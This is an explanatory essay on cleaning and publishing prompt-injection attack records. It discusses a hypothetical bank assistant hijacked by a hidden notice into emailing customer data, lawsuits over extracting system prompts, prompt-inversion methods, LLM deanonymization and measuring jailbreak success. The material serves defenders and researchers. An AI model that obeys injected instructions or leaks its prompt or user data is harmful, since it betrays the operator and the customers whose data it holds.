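Tarn Valley's system prompt is 900 words long, and most of them have nothing to do with the attack. The finder can replace the prompt with a description of what it does, such as "instructions for answering a bank's support emails, with permission to search accounts and send messages". People who want to rerun the attack need a prompt they can give a model, so the finder can write a minimal one for them.

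The safest way to write a substitute prompt is to start from an empty page and add only what the attack depended on. Rewording the original line by line would keep the bank's complaint rules in their original order, and bank staff would probably recognise them. The record should include a clear note that the finder wrote the substitute, or readers may attribute its wording to the bank.

Sometimes the prompt contains the mistake. Suppose Tarn Valley had told its assistant to obey any notice from the IT desk. Leaving out that instruction would make the model look easier to fool than it was and would hide the most useful lesson for other banks. The finder should paraphrase the instruction and leave out the other 890 or so words of the prompt.

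### Whether system prompts need protection

Security guidance commonly advises operators not to rely on keeping a system prompt secret, since a persistent user may get the model to repeat it. Operators who follow this advice keep passwords out of the prompt and enforce important limits in software. For example, Tarn Valley could program its email tool to reject outside addresses, and the limit would hold even if many people had read the assistant's instructions.

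Some developers publish their own prompts. Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) gives Anthropic as an example. However, these developers chose what to put in their prompts and when to release them. Their decision is weak support for publishing Tarn Valley's prompt, which contains a manager's name and was never meant for customers.

OpenEvidence runs an AI service that answers doctors' medical questions. Its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets*, filed in a Massachusetts federal court in February 2025, accuses Pathway, a competitor, of typing dozens of prompt injections into the service to extract its system prompt. OpenEvidence calls the prompt one of its "crown jewels". It argues that a company writes its prompt after studying its market, its users and the gaps in rival products, and that the result provides much of its competitive edge.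 Pathway cited Anthropic in its defense.

OpenEvidence accepts that companies test each other's chatbots with ordinary questions, and compares this to a soda maker buying a rival's drink and tasting it. It compares prompt injection to sneaking onto the rival's premises to get the recipe. That analogy is imperfect, because a person who asks a chatbot for its instructions is using the same text box as everyone else, not entering a place where the owner forbids visitors. But OpenEvidence also alleged that Pathway's chief medical officer got full access by using the identification number of a medical professional in Florida, which is closer to a break-in.

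Pathway Medical denied taking anything. In its June 2025 motion, it argued that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret or alleged that Pathway obtained any part of the prompt. Pathway said the main allegations concerned a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept replying that the questions were outside its scope. It also said the officer, a Canadian doctor, had no American identification number and had registered under his own name.

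In the United States, information can be a trade secret if it has value because others don't know it, its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it, and others can't readily find it out by proper means. It is unclear whether a system prompt meets these conditions. A lawyer quoted in Law360's *Trade Secrets Emerge As Path For Cos. To Protect AI Works* expected defendants to ask whether something a system reveals after a few queries can be a secret.

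The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) notes that US law permits reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it functions. Courts have held that breaking a website's terms of service doesn't make reverse engineering an improper method, though it may breach a contract. Users can also infer parts of a prompt from the answers, such as their format and whether they show sources. But this argument supports publishing such inferences more strongly than publishing a verbatim copy, because a user who notices that every answer ends with a list of sources hasn't learned the 900-word prompt that produced it.

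In Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit*, Rutgers law professor Camilla Hrdy says the field is so new that nobody knows what companies will consider their most valuable assets. The Pathway suit didn't answer that question. After Doximity, another competitor, bought Pathway, OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025 but kept the right to raise the claims again. OpenEvidence planned to pursue them in a separate suit against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence also settled with a third company, Veracity Health.

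Gershenson and Pope (2026, *Will AI Upend IP?*) concluded that the Pathway case raised the important questions and left them unanswered. The Doximity suit has since ended too. On 15 October 2026, OpenEvidence, Doximity and Pathway told the judge that they had settled in principle (Manganis, 2026, *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*). Five days later, Hughes reported that OpenEvidence and Doximity had settled (2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*). So neither suit will produce a final judgment on whether a system prompt can be a trade secret.

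The complaint is also a public account of an alleged attack, with some parts left out. OpenEvidence printed many of the prompts it attributes to Pathway Medical. It did not print its own system prompt and, according to Pathway, it omitted the chatbot's replies. Without the replies, a reader can't judge whether the prompts worked. The replies would have been more useful than the exact prompts for warning other operators.

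These disputes may matter even to a finder who isn't a competitor, because US law can treat disclosing a wrongfully obtained secret as misappropriation, as well as using it. Publication would also end any secrecy permanently, whatever a court later decided. Other banks would gain little from seeing Tarn Valley's complaint rules, so the finder has little reason to print the prompt without the bank's permission. But if a bank refuses to let anyone even describe a dangerous instruction, the finder has a much better reason to resist, because the description could let other banks avoid the same mistake.

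### Searching for leftover copies

Replacing the obvious names leaves copies that an ordinary text search can miss. The model may have repeated a name in another language, abbreviated it or spelled it out letter by letter. Its replies may also quote the system prompt that the finder has removed. Tool definitions often include sample values or internal web addresses, and in this record the search tool's name identifies the bank.

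Encoded text is harder to search. Email software often stores attachments in Base64, which converts every three bytes into four ordinary characters. The same name can take three forms, depending on where it falls within a group of three bytes, so searching for one encoded form of "Calder" would miss the others. The finder should decode the text before searching it. If the attack relied on encoding to hide its instructions, the finder can clean the decoded text and then re-encode it the same way.

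A screenshot may show the bank's logo, a browser tab, a clock or a notification from the finder's own email. Readers may be able to guess blurred text from the shapes that remain, or copy words from under a black box drawn in a PDF. Typing out the relevant part avoids both problems. The finder should also save the result as a new file, because the old one may contain an author's name, a location or a folder path that includes a username.

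Even careful people overlook version history. Systems such as Git keep earlier versions of every file, so a finder who uploads the raw record and deletes the key the next day has still published the key. Shared documents with tracked changes have the same problem. Publishing from a new repository that has never held the raw record is much easier than removing every trace of it from an old one.

### How secret scanners work

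Scanners can find many leftover keys automatically, and most start by matching patterns. If a service's keys all begin with the same few letters and have the same length, a scanner can store a rule for that format and flag whatever fits. TruffleHog found 219 types of secret in Common Crawl. Pattern matching is good at finding keys for popular services, but it would miss a key in a format that Tarn Valley's engineers invented, unless the finder wrote a rule for it. It can also miss a key that is split by a line break.

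To find keys in unknown formats, a scanner can test how random a string looks. A common measure is Shannon entropy, in bits per character:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the fraction of the string's characters that are c, and the sum covers each distinct character in the string. The string "aaaaaaaa" scores 0. The word "password" scores 2.75 because it repeats only the s, and a string of eight different characters scores 3. A string of n characters can't score more than log₂ n, so a scanner that flags only scores of 4.5 or higher misses every string shorter than 23 characters, including most passwords that people choose.

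Lowering the scanner's threshold catches more passwords but also flags harmless strings that look random, such as file hashes, order numbers and encoded images. It can also flag some of the attack text, since certain jailbreaks contain long, computer-generated strings that look like gibberish. A finder who lets the scanner delete everything it flags could remove the attack along with the keys.

A live check removes most of these false alarms. The scanner sends each candidate to the service it seems to belong to and tests whether the service accepts it. Leon's count of 11,908 includes only secrets that passed this check, and he says Common Crawl contains far more strings that merely resemble secrets. The count doesn't measure how many secrets the scanner missed. For example, TruffleHog can't confirm a password for a private system it can't reach.

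Live checks can miss secrets that have been revoked but are still in the record. Tarn Valley revokes its key before the finder runs the scan, so the check fails. A scanner that reports only live secrets, as Truffle Security's did for Common Crawl, would not report the key. The finder should therefore have the scanner list unconfirmed candidates too, and should review them. A live check also involves logging in with somebody else's credentials, so the operator should either run it or explicitly agree to it.

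### How name detectors work

Detectors for personal information use patterns too. An email address has an @ sign, and a payment card number ends in a digit that software can calculate from the others. Only about one random number in ten passes this check, so a detector can ignore most order numbers of the same length.

People's names have no such format. A detector may compare words with a list of known names, but "Grant" and "Hope" are also ordinary words, and no list contains every surname. Many tools therefore use a model trained on text in which people have marked the names. The model uses nearby words to score how likely each word is to be part of the name of a person, organisation or place. "Ms Calder" should be easy to find, but the same surname in lower case inside an email address or a file path is harder because there is no surrounding sentence to provide context.

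A general language model can detect clues that these tools miss, such as a mention of the only bank in a small town. But an attack record contains text written to hijack language models, so the cleaning model might follow the hidden notice instead of listing names. The model should run without tools or internet access, and should only propose items to replace. Ordinary software can then make the replacements and compare the two versions to show the finder whether anything else has changed.

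Each of these detectors can be judged by its recall, the share of real names (or keys) that it finds, and its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. Suppose people mark all 200 names in a set of test records, and a detector flags 250 words, of which 190 are names. Its recall is 190/200, or 95%, and its precision is 190/250, or 76%.

A detector with 95% recall can still miss names in many records. If a record contains ten different names and the detector has an independent 95% chance of finding each, it finds all ten only about 60% of the time, so around 400 of every 1,000 such records would still contain at least one real name. A publisher should accept plenty of false alarms to raise recall, because a missed name exposes someone, while a false alarm mostly takes up reviewers' time.

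A detector's advertised accuracy may not apply to attack records. If it was measured on news articles, the names were capitalized and appeared in full sentences, which is rare in tool logs. Publishers can measure the difference by planting invented names and keys in copies of their own records, where real ones tend to appear, and counting how many the detector finds. Even if it finds all of 200 planted items, its true miss rate could be as high as about 1.5% at 95% confidence, and may be higher for kinds of item that the publisher didn't plant.

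Once a detector has found a name such as "Ines Calder" anywhere in the record, software can search for every other appearance of it, including those the detector missed. This search can still miss unusual spellings, and it doesn't help with people the record mentions only once.

### Checking the record with other people

People should check the software's redactions. If two reviewers separately list the sensitive items in a batch of records, the overlap between their lists shows roughly how many items both have missed. Say one finds 40 items, the other finds 36, and 32 are on both lists. If each reviewer was equally likely to notice any item, the estimated total is 40 × 36 / 32, or 45. Together they have found 44, so perhaps one remains. The estimate is usually too low, because both reviewers tend to overlook the same items, such as a name in a file's properties.

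The finder then gives the cleaned record to someone who has never seen the original and asks them to identify the bank. This person should have a search engine, a fixed amount of time (perhaps an afternoon) and no hints. They write down their best guesses and the clues that led to them, and the finder makes those clues vaguer. A new person should make the next attempt, because the first has already seen the more specific clues. A failed attempt is only weak evidence that the record is safe, because a former employee of Tarn Valley might recognise it immediately.

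Tarn Valley should also see the cleaned version before publication. Its staff may spot identifying details that the finder missed, such as a phrase no other bank uses or a number that is actually a branch code. They can also tell the finder if a copy of the record is already public. The bank needs a deadline, such as two weeks, and clear limits on what it can ask for. It can reasonably ask the finder to remove a secret or an identifying detail, but not the fact that its assistant emailed customer data to a stranger. The finder and the bank should also agree in advance what happens if the bank doesn't reply, given how long Cognition left Rehberger waiting.

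Ines Calder's details reached someone outside the bank, even if that person was an authorised tester. The bank may have to tell her or a regulator, and replacing her name in the public record doesn't remove any such duty.

The finder logs each change while redacting the record. The private log gives the original item, its location, the replacement and the person who approved the change. A public version can list the changes in general terms, for example that the finder replaced one customer's name in four places, wrote a new system prompt and left out a screenshot. Researchers who can't reproduce the attack will then know that the new prompt may be the reason. The public log shouldn't be too exact, because stating that a deleted bank name had eleven characters would narrow the list of possible banks.

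Finally, the publisher needs a way to take records down, with an address for complaints and somebody who reads them. The publisher should hide a disputed record before investigating, since leaving it up for another week could do harm that a later correction wouldn't undo. If the complaint is justified, the publisher has to correct every edition of the collection and ask known recipients to delete their copies. The notice that replaces the record shouldn't name the operator who complained, because wording such as "removed at the request of Tarn Valley Bank" would identify the operator more clearly than the record did.

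A takedown can't remove copies that other people have already made, especially under an open licence like 0DIN's. So if a complaint concerns a key that still works, the publisher should contact whoever can revoke it before dealing with the page.

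## Whether a cleaned record still identifies the operator

A record with no names, addresses or keys can still identify the organisation it came from. Re-identification means working out whom an anonymised record describes. A reader can do this by combining details that each fit many organisations but together fit only one, or by searching for exact wording that appears in only one place.

Ordinary details can identify a person when combined. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of people in the United States.

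### Counting the organisations that fit

The anonymity set is the group of organisations that a cleaned record could describe equally well. Suppose the finder had left Tarn Valley's country and the month of the test in the bank's record. A reader could then narrow the group as follows (the numbers are invented).

| What the reader knows | Banks that fit | Share of the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
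| It is a retail bank | 4,000 | |
| It is in a particular country | 200 | 1 in 20 |
| It has an assistant that answers support emails | 20 | 1 in 10 |
| It was already using the assistant in March 2026 | 4 | 1 in 5 |

The anonymity set has 4 members (4,000 × 1/20 × 1/10 × 1/5), so a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. Leaving out the month would raise the set to 20 members. Leaving out the country instead would raise it to 80, if banks elsewhere had adopted assistants at the same rate. If the finder can remove only one of these details, it should be the country.

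The finder's cleaned record omits the country and gives only the half-year, which might leave 100 banks as possible operators. But it also names the model version, and if one bank in twenty ran that version, only five would remain.

Even a correct count can make a record look safer than it is. If one of four banks has most of the country's customers, readers will guess that one. Someone could also email the same mortgage question to all four assistants and compare the replies with the transcript. If all four banks bought their assistants from the same supplier, the record identifies the supplier even if readers can't tell which bank it was.

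### What the web-injection study released

Khodayari and colleagues' web data show how hard it is to hide a source while publishing its exact words. Site operators had written 78% of the 15,387 injections themselves, so most of the websites in the study were not victims. The operators often wanted to disrupt AI systems that collect web pages, detect those systems, or forbid them from reusing content. Around 1,500 injections were meant to manipulate reputations, for instance by demanding a positive review, and only 13 were meant to steal data. About 87% of all the injections were invisible to human visitors, so publicity could embarrass a site owner whose visitors had never noticed the text.

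According to the paper's appendix, the public package contains the strings, the scripts for collecting and processing the data, and labels for each string's objective, target, template, visibility and effectiveness. Only vetted researchers can see the web addresses, domains and other identifying metadata, and applicants must explain in a form how they plan to use the data. The paper's conference reviewers were an exception and received everything in confidence.

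The researchers also grouped strings that differed in only a few words, such as the topic of a story the model should tell, into 363 templates. Of these, 54 covered 95% of all instances. The table describes six of the ten most common templates. A host is roughly one website.

| What the template tells a model to do | Instances | Hosts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return random numbers | 3,504 | 373 |
| Repeat a fixed phrase indefinitely | 1,023 | 1,018 |
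| Direct the user to another domain | 1,262 | 1 |
| Say a fixed phrase | 550 | 1 |
| Treat the page as the authority on its topic and cite it | 541 | 1 |
| Remove certain lists and print a fixed message | 458 | 1 |

The four templates on a single host account for 2,811 instances, or 18% of the data. Another 144 templates appeared only once, so each also leads to one host. At least 148 of the 363 templates therefore have an anonymity set of a single website.

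A template found on many hosts can still identify its operator if one company runs them all. The template on 1,018 hosts has almost the same counts as X-LLM, an unusual header (information that a server sends along with a page) that carried 1,022 injections on 1,017 hosts. The match suggests that most of these hosts use the same header for the same string, perhaps because one company runs them or one piece of software configures them. Researchers at the security firm Forcepoint, quoted in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, also regard templates shared across domains as a sign of organised tooling.

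### Following a string back to its page

A reader may be able to recover the withheld addresses, because 12,075 of the injections came from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and the paper names the October 2025 edition. A reader could download the same files, search them for a rare string and note the address stored with the matching page. If the published table lists only one host for a template, the reader can stop at the first match.

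Tracing a string would still require searching a lot of text. The researchers needed about four weeks and 50 parallel workers to collect and process roughly half of that edition, about 200 tebibytes. But someone tracing a string could skip the slow work of deciding which matches were real injections.

A ready-made index would make the search much easier. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search engine that finds exact strings in 46 terabytes of internet text and retrieves the documents containing them. Anyone can use it through a public web page. It can find only pages in its index, but the paper reports that 75 machines could build an index of that size in 19 hours. Khodayari and colleagues found the other 3,312 injections using the search tools of Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected machines. Other customers could presumably use the same tools.

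Khodayari and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could trace their strings this way. The risk is an inference from their description of the data, and it is weaker for strings that many unrelated sites share.

Some strings may reveal a web address or domain without a search. The researchers replaced a job candidate's name and an email address in their printed examples, but another example still contains a full web address. The template that directs users to another domain would also reveal that domain in every exact copy, unless someone masked it. Other publications can supply what a cleaned dataset omits. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, listed links in its own report on web injections. If a string appeared in both places, a reader might be able to match it to a site.

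The email that fooled Harbour Lane's assistant was never on a public web page, so searching for its text is less likely to identify the shop. The assistant's replies may reveal more, because shops often reuse wording from their help pages. One sentence about returning a sofa could lead to the right website. Before publishing, the finder can search for short phrases from the replies, but should avoid typing a secret attack string into a search engine.

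### Recovering a system prompt from the replies

Leaving the system prompt out of a record doesn't remove all trace of it, because the prompt influenced the assistant's replies. Researchers have tried to recover a model's prompt from its output, a task they call language model inversion.

Before choosing each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. These probabilities depend on the whole prompt and are not part of the visible text. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) trained a second model to reconstruct the prompt from the probabilities for the next token. It recovered 27% of prompts exactly from Llama-2 7B, an open model. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir and Finlayson, 2025) used the probabilities from several steps of the reply, which in one case raised exact recovery from 17% to 60%. The method also performed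 well on hidden system messages, which are harder to recover.

An ordinary transcript contains the model's words but not their probabilities, so neither method would work on it directly. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024) describes a method called output2prompt that needs only text. It combines many replies to normal questions, and the paper tested it on prompts that included those of real apps in OpenAI's GPT Store. The recovered prompts were often close in meaning to the originals but did not match word for word. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) produced approximate prompts from as few as five replies, but its results depend heavily on how informative those replies are.

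Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, report reconstructing prompts almost exactly from a model's replies. They had the target model generate text, then trained a new model on that text to predict the previous token instead of the next one. Given a reply, the new model writes backwards until it produces a likely prompt. It could also reconstruct prompts from other models' replies.

These text-only methods would have a good chance only if a published transcript contained several long replies written under the same system prompt. Naming the model would help an attacker generate suitable training data. The Tarn Valley record has one short reply, about a test, which reveals very little about the bank's 900 words of instructions. But 200 records all labelled BANK-1 would give an attacker many more replies to work from, which is another reason to restart the numbering in each record.

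A recovered prompt would identify the bank only if it contained something that pointed to it. If the prompt matched the original in meaning but not in wording, an exact search wouldn't match it to a leaked copy. An attacker could still learn the bank's fraud rules from it, which may be worse for Tarn Valley than having readers guess its name.

### Identifying people from anonymised text

Language models have also made it easier to identify someone by combining clues. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns people. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 redacted interviews about people's use of AI, including 125 with scientists. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available models with web search to link 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to specific scientific works. She got around the models' safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks. Lermen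 and colleagues later judged that their own system had identified 9 of 33. Neither study had a list of true identities to check against.

Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn. They removed names, usernames and links, then gave an AI agent a description of each person and let it search the web. It correctly identified 226 of them, or 67%, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These people had never tried to hide, so they were probably easier to identify than most anonymous users.

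In a separate test, Lermen and colleagues varied the number of forum accounts that might belong to a known person. When the system was set so that 90% of the matches it named were correct, it found 68% of the true matches among 1,000 accounts and 55% among 89,000. The extra accounts gave little protection because few of them fitted the person's details equally well. A publisher who counts every bank in the world as part of the anonymity set would similarly overestimate how well the operator is hidden.

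*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sparse film ratings from the anonymised dataset released for the Netflix Prize competition. The agents reconstructed 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method. In other tests, agents linked people to records even when they were not asked to identify anyone. A defender who asks an agent to summarise an attack collection might therefore get an operator's name in the answer.

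*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) measured how much cleaning helps. Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people, so they knew every correct answer. The best systems identified 47–48% of the people. Wen and Li then changed 143 of the interviews in several ways and averaged the results across twelve model set-ups. At least one set-up had already identified the person in each of those 143 interviews, so the starting rate was high.

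| Change to the interview | Mean share identified | Characters changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.1% | 0% |
| Mask names and other standard identifiers | 62.0% | 0.42% |
| Mask them and paraphrase | 45.9% | 1.50% |
| Remove passages likely to identify the person | 35.1% | 2.64% |
| Replace true details with plausible false ones | 34.2% | 0.85% |

Masking alone left 85.3% of the people identifiable by at least one set-up. The remaining clues were often ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and the years it lasted. To find passages worth removing, Wen and Li trained a small model on the searches and results from earlier attacks. A publisher could similarly have an AI agent try to identify the operator in a cleaned record, then check which phrases the agent searched for. The publisher would need to trust the service running the agent with the record.

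### How far this applies to organisations

None of these experiments tried to identify an operator from an attack record. This could be harder than identifying an anonymous forum user, because a record may describe only one email and one reply, while the user may have posted hundreds of comments about their job and interests. But it could also be easier, because there are far fewer banks than people, and banks advertise their products.

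In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) removed company names, people, dates and price movements from news about large American companies in the S&P 500, then asked AI models to choose the right company from four in the same sector. Three commercial models were right in 62–74% of cases and an open model in 32%, against a baseline of 28%. The test was much easier than searching among all companies, and newspapers write more about these companies than about a regional bank. But the results suggest that an anonymity set of four may offer less protection than one-in-four odds, because a model may know things about the four companies that the publisher didn't consider.

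Companies can also be identified without a language model. According to Swissinfo's *Study finds Big Data eliminates confidentiality in court judgements*, researchers in Zurich linked anonymised Swiss judgments to other public data and identified the drug companies and medicines in 84% of them in less than an hour. But Lermen and colleagues cite earlier work in which even the best language models struggled to identify people in court decisions. The Swiss result probably depended more on having the right public records to compare. For an AI operator, the equivalent records might be a supplier's customer list or a press release announcing a new assistant.

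### Ways to protect the operator, and their costs

Paraphrasing defends against exact search, but a reader can still combine the facts to identify the operator. A reworded attack may also no longer work, and paraphrased text can mislead defenders. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model was worse at predicting credit-rating downgrades from company calls with investors when names and numbers were masked, and also when another model had masked and paraphrased the calls. More than half of the loss arose because the model interpreted the same passage differently without its context. An account of the Harbour Lane attack that replaced the size of each refund with "an amount" could similarly make a serious failure look trivial.

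False details reduced identification slightly more than any other change Wen and Li made to the text, but they make a record untrue. Some models also treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still identified the right person. In an attack record, a false detail might lead readers to blame a bank that wasn't involved.

Merging similar records hides each operator in a group. For instance, a publisher could print a single description saying that hidden text triggered unwanted emails at six banks during 2026. The publisher has to count organisations rather than records, since 1,262 records from one host would still describe one website. Merging loses the differences between cases, such as which model resisted longest or which bank had an extra check. It also can't cover an attack that only one operator has suffered, which may be the attack defenders most need to hear about.

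Delaying publication gives an operator time to repair its system but does little to hide the operator's identity. Khodayari and colleagues found year-old copies of most of the Common Crawl pages that contained injections in October 2025, and 66% of those copies already contained one. After a year's delay, the injected text would often still be on the live site, and even if the owner had removed it, the archived copy would remain. More banks may adopt assistants in the meantime, but a reader who knows the month of the attack can rule out banks that adopted one later. Identification tools also improve over time. With web search, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 42% of the people in Wen and Li's 143 unaltered interviews. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting.

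Publishing only the template removes names, topics and domains from the attack string while still showing how it works. Testers lose the exact wording and have to fill in the gaps themselves. A long template can remain searchable because its fixed words may be unique. The template used to make models treat a page as the authority on its topic is mostly fixed wording and appeared on a single host.

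A publisher could instead release each template's exact strings only if at least ten unrelated organisations had used them. If every host in the web study belonged to a different organisation, four of the ten most common templates would qualify. The strings for the other six, which account for 5,455 instances and over a third of the data, would be withheld, as would those for the 144 templates that appeared only once. Public users would still get the most widespread attacks but lose many of the unusual ones that help testers find weaknesses that familiar attacks miss.

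## Whether a cleaned attack can still be reproduced

Removing details to protect an operator can also stop others from repeating the attack. In Tarn Valley's cleaned record, the finder kept the wording of the hidden notice but changed the names, renamed a tool and replaced nearly all of the system prompt. If a researcher tries the cleaned version and nothing happens, the finder may have been wrong, the cleaning may have broken the attack, or the developer may have changed the model. How much this matters depends on why the researcher is repeating the attack.

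### Three reasons to repeat an attack

Readers need different parts of the record depending on what they want to find out. Some researchers want to rerun the same attack and see whether it works as often as the finder reported. A journalist or regulator may want to confirm that Tarn Valley's assistant emailed a customer's details to a stranger. Another bank may only want to test whether its own defences stop this class of attack.

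| Part of the record | To rerun the attack | To confirm the event | To test a defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack string | Exact wording | Exact wording, at least for a trusted checker | An example, plus variants |
| System prompt and tool definitions | The originals, or substitutes that give similar results | The originals | The tester's own |
| Model version and settings | Those the finder used | Those the finder used | Those the tester uses now |
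| Raw transcript and logs | Useful for comparison | Essential | Not needed |
| Operator's name and exact time | Rarely needed | Essential for the checker | Not needed |
| Rule for counting a success | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Number of runs and successes | Essential | Not needed | Useful for comparison |

A rerun can't confirm that the bank's assistant leaked the data. If the attack works on a copy of the assistant, that shows only that the leak was possible. A failed rerun doesn't rule the leak out either, because the attack may work only, say, one time in fifty. The bank's own email log would be much better evidence.

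Cleaning does the least damage to tests of a defence, because the other bank will use its own system prompt and tools anyway. It can try Tarn Valley's hidden notice as a first test. Attacks sometimes work on systems they weren't written for, as the emails from the LLMail-Inject contest did. But the bank also needs variants, because a defence that blocks the original wording may miss a paraphrase. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) tested a filter that looks for suspicious phrases. The filter blocked 4 of 20 jailbreak prompts but only 5 of 100 paraphrases of them, although these are small samples.

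### How cleaning can change the result

Changing any part of the text a model receives can affect its reply. If the finder left out an instruction to obey the IT desk, the fake notice would probably fail more often. Leaving out a rule against emailing customer data would probably make it succeed more often.

An attack can depend on the length of its prompt rather than the wording. Models can read only a limited amount of text at once, and Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) warn in *Chasing Shadows* that software may cut off anything beyond the limit. The attack on the bank might have worked only because the software dropped some of the bank's rules to make room for a long email. In that case, a two-sentence substitute would fail because it would be too short to reach the limit.

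Tool names can affect whether a cleaned attack still works because the model uses them to choose which tool to call. If the hidden notice mentions the search tool by name and the finder changes that name only in the notice or only in the tool's definition, the model may not connect the two.

Several experiments have found that an attack's success can depend on details that cleaning might change, although they didn't test cleaned records. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that wording mattered most for injections in papers that AI systems were reviewing, and that position also had a large effect. In tests of agents that use websites, *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that the wording of the user's own request changed how often an injection worked. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) found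 that injections with the correct names were slightly more successful than those with wrong ones, so replacing a name with a placeholder such as BANK-1 could weaken an attack.

Rebuilding an attack from a written description is also unreliable. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which turns published descriptions into running attacks, reports that small mismatches in prompt structure or retry rules can make an attack succeed much less often.

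The model may change too. Evertz and colleagues tried 1,000 times to extract a secret from each of two dated versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and succeeded 4.63% of the time on one and 16.11% on the other. A researcher who knew only that the model was "GPT-3.5 Turbo" wouldn't know which rate to expect. Of the 72 security and software engineering papers they reviewed, 53 didn't identify their models precisely enough, and none of those 53 acknowledged the problem.

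Downloaded models don't change through silent updates, but people often run compressed copies that store the model's numbers less precisely. In the same tests, attacks on one distribution of CodeLlama succeeded 19% of the time without compression and 58% with a common 4-bit compression. A record should therefore give the exact version, compression level, date of access and settings. Even these details may not be enough to reproduce an attack on a commercial product. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) points out that such products may surround the model with filters and other defences that outsiders can't inspect.

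Ordinary software has a similar problem. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) describes attempts to reproduce 150 software flaws from published demonstrations. The researchers failed in 32 cases, 22 of them because they couldn't recreate the environment and only 8 because the report was incomplete. Sometimes the vulnerable version was no longer available. Likewise, when a developer withdraws a closed model, outside researchers can no longer test an attack on it, however complete the record is.

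### Measuring what the cleaning cost

The finder has both versions of the record, so they can measure the effect of cleaning before publishing. Suppose they build a private copy of Tarn Valley's assistant with invented customers and run each version of the attack 20 times in fresh sessions. The original succeeds 12 times and the cleaned version 5 times.

| Version | Successes | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
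| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 12 of 20 | 60% | 39–78% |
| Cleaned | 5 of 20 | 25% | 11–47% |

The intervals come from the Wilson method, which works reasonably well for small samples. They show roughly which true success rates are compatible with the results. The observed drop is 35 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from about 4 to 58 points. If cleaning had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 5% of the time. So cleaning probably weakened the attack, but the attack may have lost very little of its effectiveness or nearly all of it. If the finder ran each version 200 times and got the same rates, the interval for the drop would shrink to about 26 to 44 points.

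The finder should publish how many times they tried the cleaned attack and how many times it worked. If it works 25% of the time, a researcher who tries it five times has a 24% chance of seeing it fail every time. Without the counts, the researcher might conclude that the finder made the attack up.

The finder can also restore one original detail at a time to find which change weakened the attack. If the attack works again with the search tool's original name, the finder could try a neutral name with the same structure, such as "examplebank_customer_search". Changes can interact, so the final version for publication needs its own set of runs.

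### Why success rates from different studies don't compare

A researcher might want to compare the cleaned attack's 25% with a figure from another paper. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They say a comparison is meaningful only if the studies estimate quantities that make sense to compare and each study measures its quantity accurately.

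Their main example is a paper that reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The older method's rate was based on one response to each harmful request. The new method's rate was based on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, generated under 49 settings and picked by a scoring model. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the new method could have scored far higher without being better on any single attempt.

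Counting successes this way would also hide how much cleaning weakened the attack in the Tarn Valley example. If the finder counted the attack as successful whenever at least one of 20 runs worked, the original would almost certainly succeed. The cleaned version, at 25% per run, would succeed 99.7% of the time, so both rates would round to 100%.

Simply repeating a harmful request can work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests to a Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, sampled 50 responses to each at a setting that made them highly varied, and got at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had a success rate of 88%. The two studies used different judges to decide what counted as a success, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of the jailbreak's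 apparent strength could have come from the number of attempts.

Judges make mistakes, which can create a difference where none exists. If s is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge counts, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average:

measured rate = t × s + f × (1 − s)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems succeed half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. This would happen if, for instance, the judge marked 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed attacks as successful on one system, and 76% and 16% on the other.

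Cleaning an attack can cause a program to score a successful run as a failure. Suppose the program counts Tarn Valley's attack as a success when the outgoing email contains text in the format of the bank's keys. In the cleaned version, the email contains "KEY-1", so the program records a failure even though the assistant behaved exactly as before. The finder has to adapt the program and check its results by hand on some runs of both versions.

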